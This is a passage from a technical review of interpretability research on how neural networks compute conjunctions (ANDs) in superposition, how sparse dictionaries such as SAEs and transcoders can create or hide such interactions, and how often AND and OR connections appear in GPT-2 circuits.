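Their appendix also describes a shortcut that obtains every component's correction from one product, in which v contains all the changes. If the experiments used it, each correction included the component's own curvature plus half the sum of its cross terms, which don't belong in an estimate of patching one component alone.

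Exact measurements may be a better use of computing time than second derivatives, even for single components. Zhang and colleagues patched 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B, made up of a representative sample and the neurons with the largest estimated effects. They then shifted the estimates for all the unpatched neurons by the median error in the representative sample. At the settings they tested, this method gave lower errors than one-step corrections, multi-step corrections or integrated gradients.

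The method works because most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. Interaction effects are positive for ANDs and negative for ORs, so a single shift would probably help much less with pairs.

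## How many ANDs a small layer can compute

Most ANDs in the earlier examples had a dedicated unit, such as a transcoder feature with a high threshold. A layer built this way needs one neuron for every pair of inputs it combines, which means 4,950 neurons for all pairs of 100 inputs and about 500 billion for a million inputs. But if only a few inputs are on at once, a layer can compute the same ANDs with far fewer neurons by spreading each AND over many shared ones.

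### Superposition

A layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions can interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

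In the simplest case, two features share a single number h. The first adds to h and the second subtracts from it. If the two are rarely on together, ReLU(h) nearly always recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a linear readout can't do this, because it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) relates the problem to compressed sensing, which recovers mostly-zero signals from few measurements. Known limits on that recovery also limit how many features a layer can hold.

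Storing features is easier than computing with them, because an AND is a new value that the layer has to produce while keeping interference low.

### The universal-AND problem

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute every pairwise AND. There are m inputs, each on or off, and at most s of them are on. For every pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within ε of the correct answer, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. Their solution has three steps:

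1. Connect each neuron to each input with probability p. Every connection has a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus 1, or 0 if none are on. It therefore fires only when at least two of its inputs are on.
3. To read "A AND B", average the outputs of all the neurons that receive both A and B.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and 1,250 neurons, and p is 0.2. Each neuron receives about 20 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 50 neurons. A third input, C, reaches about 10 of the 50 neurons shared by A and B. The average readings for "A AND B" are:

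| Inputs that are on | Outputs of the 50 shared neurons | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | all 50 output 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 40 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.2 |
| A | all 50 output 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 10 output 1 | 0.2 |
| A, C and D | 16 output 1, 2 output 2 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 2 output 1 | 0.04 |

The signal is the reading of 1 in the first row. The interference is the extra 0.2 in the second row and the false readings in the last three. With at most three inputs on, a cutoff of 0.7 separates true from false on average. The true readings are never below 1, because every shared neuron outputs at least 1 when A and B are both on. The false reading with A, C and D on has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it rarely reaches 0.7, but with about 47 million such cases, thousands would still cross the cutoff.

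The method works only when few inputs are on. If A and five others are on but B is off, the false reading averages 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as a true reading with only A and B on.

### The theorem and its error bound

Each extra active input adds about p to a false reading, so p should be small. But a pair of inputs shares only about p²d neurons, where d is the total number of neurons, and an average over too few neurons is unreliable. Hänni and colleagues therefore set p = log²m/√d. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons regardless of the layer's size, while p shrinks as the layer grows.

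For a fixed s, this gives an error of order log⁴m/√d. To keep the error below ε, the layer needs

d = O(log⁸m / ε²)

neurons. This grows more slowly than any power of m, while the number of ANDs grows as m². The same design also computes three-way ANDs if every bias is −2 and the connections are denser.

The theorem is about very large m, and it may save nothing at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion, five times as many neurons as using one for each AND. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this isn't an estimate of the number needed, but it shows how little the formula guarantees in practice. The 100-input example did better because it allowed much larger errors.

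The layer needs more neurons if its inputs are themselves in superposition, because it must first recover each input approximately from overlapping directions. The theorem for this case gives about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract comes from its result for deep networks. In a deep network, small errors in one layer's ANDs would grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the errors.

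### Choosing which ANDs to compute

Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, but a network that needs particular ANDs in particular places must also store that choice in its weights. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this fact to prove a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a single architecture that can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, with the weights determining which list. Each list requires different weights, so the weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are lists.

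For example, the 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs can appear in 4,950! orders, and specifying one order takes about 53,600 bits. If the layer had all its weights in one square matrix at 8 bits each, it would need at least 82 neurons.

In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, although they can represent exponentially many in n. The bound still applies if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

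Adler and Shavit also give a construction that needs O(√m′ log m′) neurons, which is close to the lower bound. It is error-free and can be repeated over many layers. It mostly gives each AND its own random set of neurons and connects both inputs to that set, whereas Hänni's design gives each input a random set and uses the overlaps. Inputs used in very many ANDs would cause too much interference, so Adler and Shavit handle them separately.

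The guarantee covers at most two active inputs. Allowing up to v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v · 2^v · log m. For ten active inputs, the 2^v term alone is 1,024, and the cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token.

With inputs in superposition, Hänni's layer computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons, far below Adler and Shavit's minimum for that many ANDs. Shi and colleagues explain that the results appear to conflict because the tasks differ. Hänni's layer computes the AND of every pair, which is the same function every time, so its weights don't need to specify which ANDs to compute. The readout selects and arranges the useful ANDs, and Hänni's count excludes the readout's weights.

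### What trained networks learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs were on in any of eight pairs. There were enough neurons for each pair to have its own, but the trained network used shared neurons. For example, six neurons responded to "x₃ AND x₁₁", and one of those six also responded to three other ANDs. When x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, were both on, two neurons gave a false positive signal, and a neuron with a negative output weight counteracted it.

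A network that shares neurons is therefore not necessarily short of space. Adler and colleagues suspect that training is more likely to find overlapping solutions because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones. In a harder test with four-way ANDs, the error began to rise once there were about as many ANDs as hidden neurons, so trained networks may fall well short of the theoretical capacity.

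In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal-AND problem. The standard setting had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout for each pair of inputs. Neither the inputs nor the outputs were in superposition, so the only bottleneck was the number of neurons. Because most pairs have both inputs off, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two inputs on counted equally.

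The networks learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron received every input and contributed to every AND. Each neuron used only two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair A and B, there are therefore four kinds of neuron. This table gives their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off:

| Inputs that are on | Both weights 0.1 | A 0.1, B −0.25 | A −0.25, B 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 | Reading |
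|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout averages each kind of neuron, adds the averages for neurons with equal weights, subtracts the averages for neurons with unequal weights, and multiplies the result by 4. What the layer computes depends largely on the readout, since a different readout of the same neurons gives XOR. That readout adds the two middle columns, subtracts twice the "both −0.25" column, and multiplies the result by 20/3.

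Other active inputs add noise, but much of it cancels because the readout subtracts some neurons from others. In this simplified circuit with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on, the reading averages 1.05 when A and B are both on, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Otherwise it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.06 if only one of them is on and 0.12 if neither is. In the sparse example, by contrast, interference could only raise the reading.

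Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d in the dense circuit and to s/(√d log²m) in Hänni's sparse one. By these estimates, the dense circuit is more accurate in large layers as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Newgas acknowledges that the argument relies on unproved approximations. The experiment is also a weak test of the sparse design, which is meant for much larger layers. At 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, Hänni's formula with natural logarithms gives p = 0.67, so the sparse circuit would have about two thirds of all possible connections.

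Newgas found no sign that the networks used one neuron per AND, even when they had enough neurons to do so. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. When ten or more inputs were on, the networks began to fail, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. Some learned to output about 0.4 for each input of the pair that was on, which is a plain sum with an interaction effect of zero.

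A related experiment gave a network 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once. The network did better than it would have by computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a quirk of the setup, which mixed other inputs into each target. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

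In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well, though its outputs were roughly 19% too small. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. This resembles Hänni's sparse design much more than Newgas's dense circuit, although the task contained no ANDs. With squared error, the same network computed half the ReLUs and ignored the others. The kind of circuit that training finds therefore depends on the task and the loss.

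### Looking for ANDs without their own neurons

An AND spread over many neurons is easy to miss. In the layer with 1,250 neurons, each neuron fires when any two of its 20 inputs are active, so it contributes to about 190 ANDs. A researcher who read the examples that activated it most would see no clear pattern. Ablation would not help much either, because silencing one of the 50 neurons shared by A and B lowers the reading only from 1 to 0.98.

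A researcher can detect the AND by turning A and B on and off and measuring their interaction effect on the combined reading. The effect is 1 with all other inputs off and 0.8 with C on. Comparing weights across neurons can also work. Adler and colleagues matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size across the hidden neurons. This recovered nearly all the pairs whenever the network had learned its task well.

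The opposite mistake is to assume that the network uses every AND that can be read from a layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout adds neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. In practice, when Newgas trained only the readout on top of a frozen random layer, the readout weights followed a similar pattern and the loss was somewhat higher. A linear probe trained to detect "A AND B" may therefore succeed even if no later layer uses that AND, so showing that the network relies on it requires an intervention.

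None of these results show that language models compute ANDs in superposition. The theory predicts that a model computing ANDs this way would correct small errors in its activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports indirect signs of such correction in six models but acknowledges other possible explanations.

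## How the choice of dictionary creates or removes interactions

Whether two inputs interact depends on which variables are treated as the inputs. ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND of a and b, but it is also a function of the single quantity a + b, and a function of one input has no interactions. Similarly, the product xy equals (u² − v²)/4 when u = x + y and v = x − y, so x and y interact but u and v do not.

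The inputs to an interaction in a language model are usually dictionary features. Training a dictionary for accuracy and sparsity does not guarantee that its features will match the quantities the model uses. An AND between features may therefore come from the dictionary rather than from the model's computation.

### Composed features

Suppose a layer writes a vector R when its input is red and a vector T when its input is a triangle, and adds the two for a red triangle. Let r and t be 1 or 0 depending on whether the input is red and whether it is a triangle. A transcoder could describe this layer with one feature for "red" and one for "triangle", or with these three:

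| Feature | Activation | Vector it writes | Interaction effect of r and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red triangle" | ReLU(r + t − 1) | R + T | 1 |
| "Red, not a triangle" | ReLU(r − t) | R | −1 |
| "Triangle, not red" | ReLU(t − r) | T | −1 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the layer exactly. The second contains an AND and two AND NOTs, but the layer's output is still additive because their interactions sum to (R + T) − R − T = 0.

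A sparsity penalty can favour the second dictionary. As *Tree SAE* (2026) points out, a composed feature can give the same reconstruction with fewer active features, such as one instead of two for a red triangle. A penalty on total activation has a similar effect. If R and T are perpendicular and every decoder vector has length 1, the total activation is 1 + 1 = 2 with the separate features and √2 ≈ 1.41 with the composed one.

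*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. A small network was trained to store four features in two dimensions. The features formed two sets of two, like two colours and two shapes, and every example combined one feature from each set. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned directions for these combinations, whatever the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty. When 75% of the examples instead contained only one feature, the SAEs found the separate features more often, but not reliably. Adding a penalty on similar directions did not help.

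Commenters on the post objected that the experimenters had chosen which features counted as "true". An SAE is trained only on the activations, which in this data varied mainly along the directions of the pairs. Anders accepted this for the first dataset, in which the two features in each example were always equally strong. The objection applies less to the test with mostly single features, but the results of that test were mixed. The setup was also unusual in having as many pairs as features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes there would be 200 features and 10,000 pairs, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the separate features when each pair is rare. Composed features are therefore most likely when two features often occur together.

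A related problem, absorption, creates AND NOTs. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), SAEs trained on four artificial features recovered all four when the features fired independently. But when one feature fired only if a more common one did, the SAE merged the common feature's direction into the rarer feature and left the common one off whenever the rarer one fired. In a language model, a feature for female names might not fire on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature already includes the female-name direction. A researcher could mistake this for the model using "Lily" to suppress "female name".

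### Conjunctions that the model does not compute

These errors are more serious in a transcoder, which is supposed to show how a layer computes its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example of a transcoder inventing a conjunction. The original model computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each output depends on one input, so there are no interactions. Transcoders trained on random inputs recovered these ReLUs almost exactly. Olah then made about 5% of the training data copies of a single point p, whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned an extra "datapoint feature", which adds p · ReLU(λ p·x − b) to the output.

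With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is a three-way AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. The transcoder's ordinary features for the three inputs had also shifted so that they no longer fired on p, and the transcoder could then produce the right output with one active feature instead of three. An attribution graph for p would attribute each of the first three outputs to all three inputs, although the real model uses only one input for each. Olah found that such features required both repeated data and a sparsity penalty.

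The unfaithful transcoder has the right output at p but the wrong slopes. In the original model, the slope of y₁ with respect to x₂ is 0, but the datapoint feature above makes it 1. Olah therefore penalised the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian (the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input) and the model's. This removed the datapoint feature, though some other features remained slightly off. Olah does not recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because superposition probably adds many small slopes that are not worth modelling. He describes all these results as very preliminary.

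Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's attribution graphs use, can also turn several steps into one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that has hand-set weights and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and a neuron in the second layer fires when both XORs are true. Transcoders with separate features for each layer kept both steps.

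The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features, four of which were four-way ANDs for the four inputs that make the expression true. The real network never combines all four input variables in one step.

The likely reason is that an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. If a feature writes equally strongly to N layers, the usual penalty on the combined length of its decoder vectors grows only with √N. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation, but nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 well enough to check. One commenter reported that penalising each layer's decoder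 vectors separately made little difference to this imbalance in Qwen 3, so the explanation may be incomplete.

### Penalising features that share a neuron

Some researchers have tried to train dictionaries with fewer interactions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations at many layers from one shared set of features. Its measure of interaction comes from work on compact proofs, which aim to prove that a model performs well using less computation than running it on every example. Such a proof would be short if one could work out each feature's effect on a layer separately and add up the effects. The error from doing so is

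‖f(Wu) − Σ_v g_v(u_v)‖

where f is the layer, u contains the feature activations, W is the decoder and g_v is the effect assigned to feature v alone.

For an MLP, the researchers treat each neuron as if it responded only to its dominant feature, the one that supplies the largest input to it on that token. They then bound the error from ignoring the others. If i is the dominant feature of neuron k and j is another feature, the interaction metric is

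M_k(i, j) = ‖w_k‖ · |c_jk| / N

where c_jk is the input that j supplies to the neuron, w_k is the neuron's vector of output weights and N is a normalising factor for the layer.

This metric measures how much features share neurons, which sets an upper bound on how much they can interact there, but it differs from the interaction effect I. Suppose two features supply inputs of 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron, and ‖w_k‖ and N are both 1. If the bias is 0, the neuron outputs 5 with both features and 3 or 2 with only one, so I is 0. If the bias is −4, it outputs 1 with both and 0 with either alone, which is an AND. The metric is 2 in both cases because it does not depend on the bias.

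The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature supplied 30% of a neuron's total input from features, measured by absolute value. Adding a penalty on the average size of the inputs from all the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with about a 20% increase in loss. Much of the sharing of neurons among features in the standard crosscoder was therefore avoidable, which suggests that it came from the dictionary.

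The researchers also removed every input to each neuron except the one from its dominant feature and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the second of the model's four layers, the standard crosscoder kept 10% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, while a crosscoder trained with a penalty of strength 200 kept 63%. The dominant feature varies from neuron to neuron, so the 63% figure does not mean that one feature explains the layer.

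The 80% share required a penalty of strength 1,000. At that strength, the full reconstruction in this layer recovered only half as much loss as it did without a penalty. The penalty therefore degraded the model's behaviour much more than one would expect from a 20% rise in reconstruction loss.

The interaction metric ignores biases, so it is important to compare it with Shapley–Taylor scores, which account for them. The researchers computed these scores for single features and pairs on each neuron's output, then used them to choose what to ablate. The results were qualitatively similar to those from the interaction metric. The penalty also moved credit from pairs to single features, so it seems to reduce actual interactions as well as sharing. The metric requires much less computation than the scores, since the amount grows only linearly with the number of features.

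The penalty did not seem to make features harder to interpret. Explanations written by GPT-4o identified when features were active about equally well with and without it. However, these tests would not show whether the crosscoder had reduced sharing by learning composed features. If "red" and "triangle" feed the same neuron, replacing them with "red triangle" leaves the neuron with one dominant feature, which is also easy to interpret.

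The trade-off between sharing and reconstruction was similar in larger TinyStories models and in the Pythia family, but all of these are small compared with frontier models. The metric also covers only MLP layers.

### Making connections sparse

Another approach is to reduce the number of connections between features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalize the absolute slope of each output feature with respect to each input feature. Only 32 features are active on each side, so each token requires computing at most 1,024 slopes. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

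In Pythia-410M, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes, with only a small loss in reconstruction quality. The slopes were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up structure the model has learned.

Sparse connections make conjunctions easier to find. An output feature with 32 inputs has 496 pairs that might interact, while one with four inputs has six. But the penalty on slopes does not specifically target interactions. When both inputs to an AND are on, its slopes are large, and the penalty treats them like the slopes of a sum. When the AND is off, its slopes may be zero, in which case the penalty has no effect on it.

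Farnik and colleagues also report that the MLP is mostly linear when described in these features. When they subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. This is good evidence that the slopes are meaningful, but the test changed one input at a time, so it does not show that interactions are rare.

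*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for comparing how sparse such connections are. It ranks the connections between two SAEs using integrated gradients, keeps only the top n, and measures how far the model's predictions differ from the original ones. It repeats this for various values of n. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means that a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original ones.

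On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary SAEs overall, doing better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues also introduced Staircase SAEs, in which each layer can reuse features from earlier layers. Across whole transformer blocks, these scored 63% better than ordinary SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms. The relative score is less convincing because adding inactive features can improve it.

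"Interaction sparsity" in SCALAR means few important connections. A layer that only adds two features and a layer that computes their AND could need the same two connections and get the same score. Removing one input to the AND would probably worsen the model's predictions, but the score would not show that an AND was responsible.

### Products in the decoder

The opposite strategy is to include interactions in the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder but add products of features to the decoder:

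x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z contains the feature activations, z ⊗ z contains every product of two activations, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z contains every product of three. The matrices A, B and Γ determine which vectors the single features, pairs and triples add to the output. When λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, this is an ordinary SAE.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own vector. PolySAE instead combines the features into a small number of weighted sums, typically 64, and squares each sum. Suppose one sum gives "star" a weight of 0.5 and "coffee" a weight of 0.4. Its square is

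(0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂)² = 0.25z₁² + 0.16z₂² + 0.4z₁z₂

Only the last term is an interaction. If "star" is active at 2 and "coffee" at 3, that term equals 2.4. A matrix then turns the squares into vectors. In GPT-2 small, all this increases the number of parameters by about 3%.

In the paper's main example, "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks", and their product adds something that neither feature contributes alone. An ordinary SAE would have to represent the company with a separate "Starbucks" feature or as a sum of "star" and "coffee". The one in this comparison activated a feature associated with Apple and Google.

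Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They tested how well a single feature could classify texts by properties such as topic, language and sentiment. PolySAE raised the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 8 points. The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 small but only 3 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. However, reconstruction error was higher with PolySAE in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in only three. One would expect the error to fall if the activations contained many products that ordinary SAEs could not express.

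Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the pair terms simply reflect which features often occur together. They calculated each pair's strength from the decoder weights and counted how often both features were active across a million texts. The correlation was 0.06, which is good evidence that the pair terms do not just track how often features occur together. The covariance between ordinary SAE features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, but this result is less informative because covariance is itself a measure of how features vary together.

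A low correlation also does not show that the pairs are meaningful. When GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs, only about 12% (8,550 potentially useful combinations) scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined concept.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. Compared with no steering, steering with PolySAE made the target word more likely relative to other words on 71% of prompts, and it worked better than steering with the ordinary SAE on 21 of the concepts. But they steered by adding the two features' individual directions, so the experiment did not test the product terms. The results suggest that training with product terms improved the individual features.

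A product in the decoder also does not show that the model multiplies anything. GPT-2 could recognise "Starbucks" from its spelling and store it as one direction, and PolySAE would represent that direction as the product of "star" and "coffee". PolySAE may therefore add an interaction where an ordinary dictionary would correctly have a single feature.

### Training interactions away or representing them

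The better strategy depends on where the interaction came from. If the dictionary created it, as with Olah's datapoint feature, it is better to train it away. If the model itself combines two inputs, it is better to represent both, because a dictionary that merges them simplifies the graph by hiding the step a researcher may want to understand. Composed features can still be correct. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 responds to a combination that the model uses to work out the answer.

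Olah distinguishes a dictionary's faithfulness, whether it captures the model's real mechanisms, from its simplicity, whether it does so in the cleanest way. He worries more about faithfulness, because an overly complicated dictionary mostly makes the work harder, while an unfaithful one can lead to false conclusions. That seems right for conjunctions, since extra pairs take time to check, but a researcher who trusts a false AND will be wrong about what happens when an input is removed.

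Some evidence suggests that transcoders are a reasonable starting point. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a test model of the same name with known features, a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. But 0.71 is far from perfect, since an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has the same similarity to each of them.

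Results on larger models are less encouraging. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of six transcoders matched those of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a baseline built from the model's own neurons. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all the match. The other features may still help describe what a layer represents, but this result is a reason to distrust gates inferred from them.

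Matching slopes also don't establish a conjunction, since an AND whose inputs are both on can have the same slopes as a plain sum. A better test is to add and remove the two inputs in the original layer and compute the interaction effect on its output. For the layer that adds R and T, this effect is zero even if the dictionary contains a "red triangle" feature. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make features interact even when the decoder only adds them, so the effect on the model's final answer must be measured separately.

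This test still uses a dictionary to choose the inputs, so researchers could repeat it with dictionaries trained with different sparsity penalties, and with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. An AND that appears with only one dictionary is more likely to be an artefact.

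## How common conjunctions are in language models

The number of conjunctions researchers find in a model depends on which parts they count them between, because the same layer can contain an AND in one dictionary and none in another. Researchers have looked for interactions between a model's components, between SAE features and between the words of a prompt. They have found some in all three cases, but additive effects are usually larger.

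### Connections in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues counted AND, OR and additive connections between the components of GPT-2 small, mainly attention heads and MLPs. They used three tasks:

- **Repeated names:** the task with sentences such as the one about Alice and Bob.
- **Years:** the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.
- **Agreement:** the model completes "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

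The study used three existing methods to search for the important connections, or edges. ACDC, a greedy search, removes edges one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a cutoff. EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients. EdgePruning trains a mask, which assigns each edge a number that determines whether it is kept.

Each method was run with both noising and denoising. An edge was labelled AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did.

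To check these labels on the repeated-names task, they removed one or two random edges into the same component, 30 times for each component. They measured the effect on the output as a KL divergence, which is a distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. The results for each type of edge were:

| Edges into the component | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
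| Only one intact | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction effect I | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

The interaction effect is 88% of the joint effect for the AND edges and close to zero for the additive ones. This is partly true by definition, since an AND edge is one that matters when everything else is intact but not when everything else is corrupted. But the test also shows that an AND edge usually depends on another edge into the same component.

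In the repeated-names circuit that ACDC found, AND edges into a component usually came from components with different functions. For example, the heads that copy the answer needed input from both induction heads and the heads that suppress the repeated name. OR edges into a component nearly always came from components with the same function, which seem to be backups for one another. Earlier research identified these functions without using the AND and OR labels, so the pattern is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, though it comes from one task and one search method.

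The proportions of AND, OR and additive edges depended heavily on the method. In circuits of 5,000 edges for the years task, EdgePruning found 1,167 AND edges, 911 OR edges and 2,922 additive edges, while EAP found 1,355, 1,186 and 2,459. ACDC's totals were closer together, ranging from 1,359 to 2,114. So additive edges made up 58% of the circuit with EdgePruning but at most 42% with ACDC. The other two tasks gave similar results.

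Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how each method selects edges. EdgePruning favours edges with large individual effects. If an AND contributes 0.8 to the output through two edges, each edge gets 0.4, and the mask may drop both and keep an additive edge that contributes 0.5. This equal split of credit, which also makes an AND look like an average, therefore makes ANDs look rarer. ACDC does not have this bias because it only checks whether an edge's effect exceeds a cutoff.

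The additive gates also had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects of about the same size. So a circuit can have many AND edges even though most of its output comes from sums.

### From AND edges to AND gates

The number of AND edges can be much larger than the number of conjunctions. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit has four edges:

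| Edge | Found by noising? | Found by denoising? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" to the head | Yes | No | AND |
| The head to the neuron | Yes | No | AND |
| "Peace" to the neuron | Yes | No | AND |
| The neuron to the output | Yes | Yes | Additive |

Three of the four edges are labeled AND, but the circuit contains only one AND, at the neuron. The edge from "Nobel" to the head gets the label because restoring it has no effect while "Peace" is missing, even though the head only copies its input. Chen and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that each component connects directly to the output, because gates in between make the effects hard to separate. Most components in a real circuit do not meet this condition.

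The counts also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If noising finds 100 edges and denoising finds only 60, at least 40 edges must be labeled AND, whatever the model does. Chen and colleagues compared denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges with a noising circuit of 100, and found that the labels were most reliable when the sizes were about equal. But if the sizes are exactly equal, there must be as many AND edges as OR edges, since each count is the circuit size minus the number of shared edges. The ratio of ANDs to ORs is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

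Some of the disagreement between the two circuits is also random. When Chen and colleagues repeated EdgePruning on the years task with different random seeds, noising circuits of 5,000 edges differed from one another by at least 565 edges on average, so each had at least about 280 edges that another lacked. They attribute this to OR gates, because a search that needs only one of several backups can pick any of them. Whatever the cause, a comparison with a denoising circuit could label some of these edges AND by chance.

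The same team has since applied the labels to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though not for counting. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose which parts of a model to retrain so that it forgets dangerous knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The type of gate matters because changing one input is enough to disable an AND, whereas all the inputs to an OR must be changed.

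In a test where a model had to forget knowledge about cyberattacks but still recognise sentiment, CLUE kept 91% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 77% for the best alternative, and forgot slightly more about cyberattacks. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because CLUE also retrained the selected parts in two stages. CLUE treated additive gates as ORs in the circuit to be forgotten and as ANDs in the circuit to be kept. This is sensible for editing, but it means CLUE's ANDs include plain sums.

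Any count of conjunctions also describes a model at only one point in its training. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning and found that the important components changed substantially, even on a task where the model was already over 85% accurate. Attention components changed more than MLPs.

### How well SAE features add up

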